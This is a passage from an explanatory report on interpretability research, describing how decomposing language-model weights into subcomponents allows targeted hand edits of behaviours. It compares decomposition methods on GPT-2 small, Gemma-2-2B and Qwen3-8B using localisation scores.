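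LoRA also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used the same subcomponent to find its training examples. Without a decomposition, one would have to collect examples another way, which is easy for emoticons but might not be for a subtler behaviour. The researchers think hand edits may be useful where good examples are scarce, or where people need to understand what an edit does. But hand editing requires decomposing the model first, which takes much more work than training LoRA on a few hundred short texts.

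They also expect that better hand edits are possible, since this was the first technique they tried. The one layer after the edited layer also reads the new output, which may cause some of the side effects. A different write vector might avoid this. Another option is to use LoRA to set what the edit writes, while restricting what it reads to the read vectors of chosen subcomponents.

Most behaviours are harder to edit. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model closes an angle bracket in a mathematical expression. They found a simple account with 14 subcomponents, but it failed when they removed the other subcomponents in damaging combinations. Removing two subcomponents from the full model cut the probability of the closing bracket from 55% to 5%, so a small edit can suppress the behaviour. Rewriting it would be harder. For a similar prediction two tokens earlier, an account needed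 162 subcomponents to withstand such removals.

### Decomposing larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) describes a method that also works on larger models. VPD scores a split partly by the model's final predictions, so the training signal has to pass back through every later layer. Cao and colleagues instead require the components to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. They also tie each component to one feature of the residual stream, like those a sparse autoencoder finds, and switch the component on only when that feature is active.

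Cao and colleagues tested their method on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. To check whether the components had recognisable roles, they showed a language model four texts on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For Qwen3-8B, it picked correctly 57% of the time with their components and 22% with VPD's, where guessing would give 20%. VPD's low score may partly reflect the difficulty of tuning it for a model it was not designed for, as they found that its penalty for using too many components was often either too weak or too strong.

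They tested whether editing the weights could change a chosen feature without changing others. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, picked one of its features as the target, and estimated which components affected that feature most. They then removed up to 50 of these components from the weights and ran the model on a million tokens. The localisation score is the change in the target feature divided by the change in the other features. They compared each score with the score from removing the same number of random components.

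The table shows how many times better each method did than a random removal, with the localisation score in brackets. The transcoder row treats each transcoder feature as a component with one read vector and one write vector.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' main method | 3.1 (0.040) | 2.7 (0.013) | 6.7 (0.053) |
| Transcoder | 3.0 (0.049) | 4.3 (0.012) | 2.5 (0.050) |
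| VPD | 0.9 (0.017) | 0.5 (0.004) | 0.9 (0.020) |

Comparing each method with random removal exaggerates the main method's lead. In Qwen, the main method's localisation score was nearly the same as the transcoder's. Its ratio to the random-removal score was much higher, mainly because removing its components at random was less precise. Its localisation score was also less than three times VPD's, although its ratio was more than seven times as high.

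Even the best of these scores means that the change in the target feature was only about 5% of the change in the others. Some spillover is unsurprising with tens of thousands of other features, but this is still far from a clean edit. The test also measured only features at the output of one matrix, not whether the model would then write what an editor wanted.

Cao and colleagues came closer to editing a behaviour in GPT-2 small. They decomposed all 72 of its attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 components and studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found an attention head that attends to the repeated name, here "John", and helps later heads avoid it. Removing one component from this head's query matrix and one from its key matrix greatly weakened its attention to the repeated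 name.

Some components were broader than an editor might want. In another head, which helps detect the repetition, the researchers expected a component for the token after "John" but found one that responds to the token after any name. Changing its output would also affect sentences about Mary.
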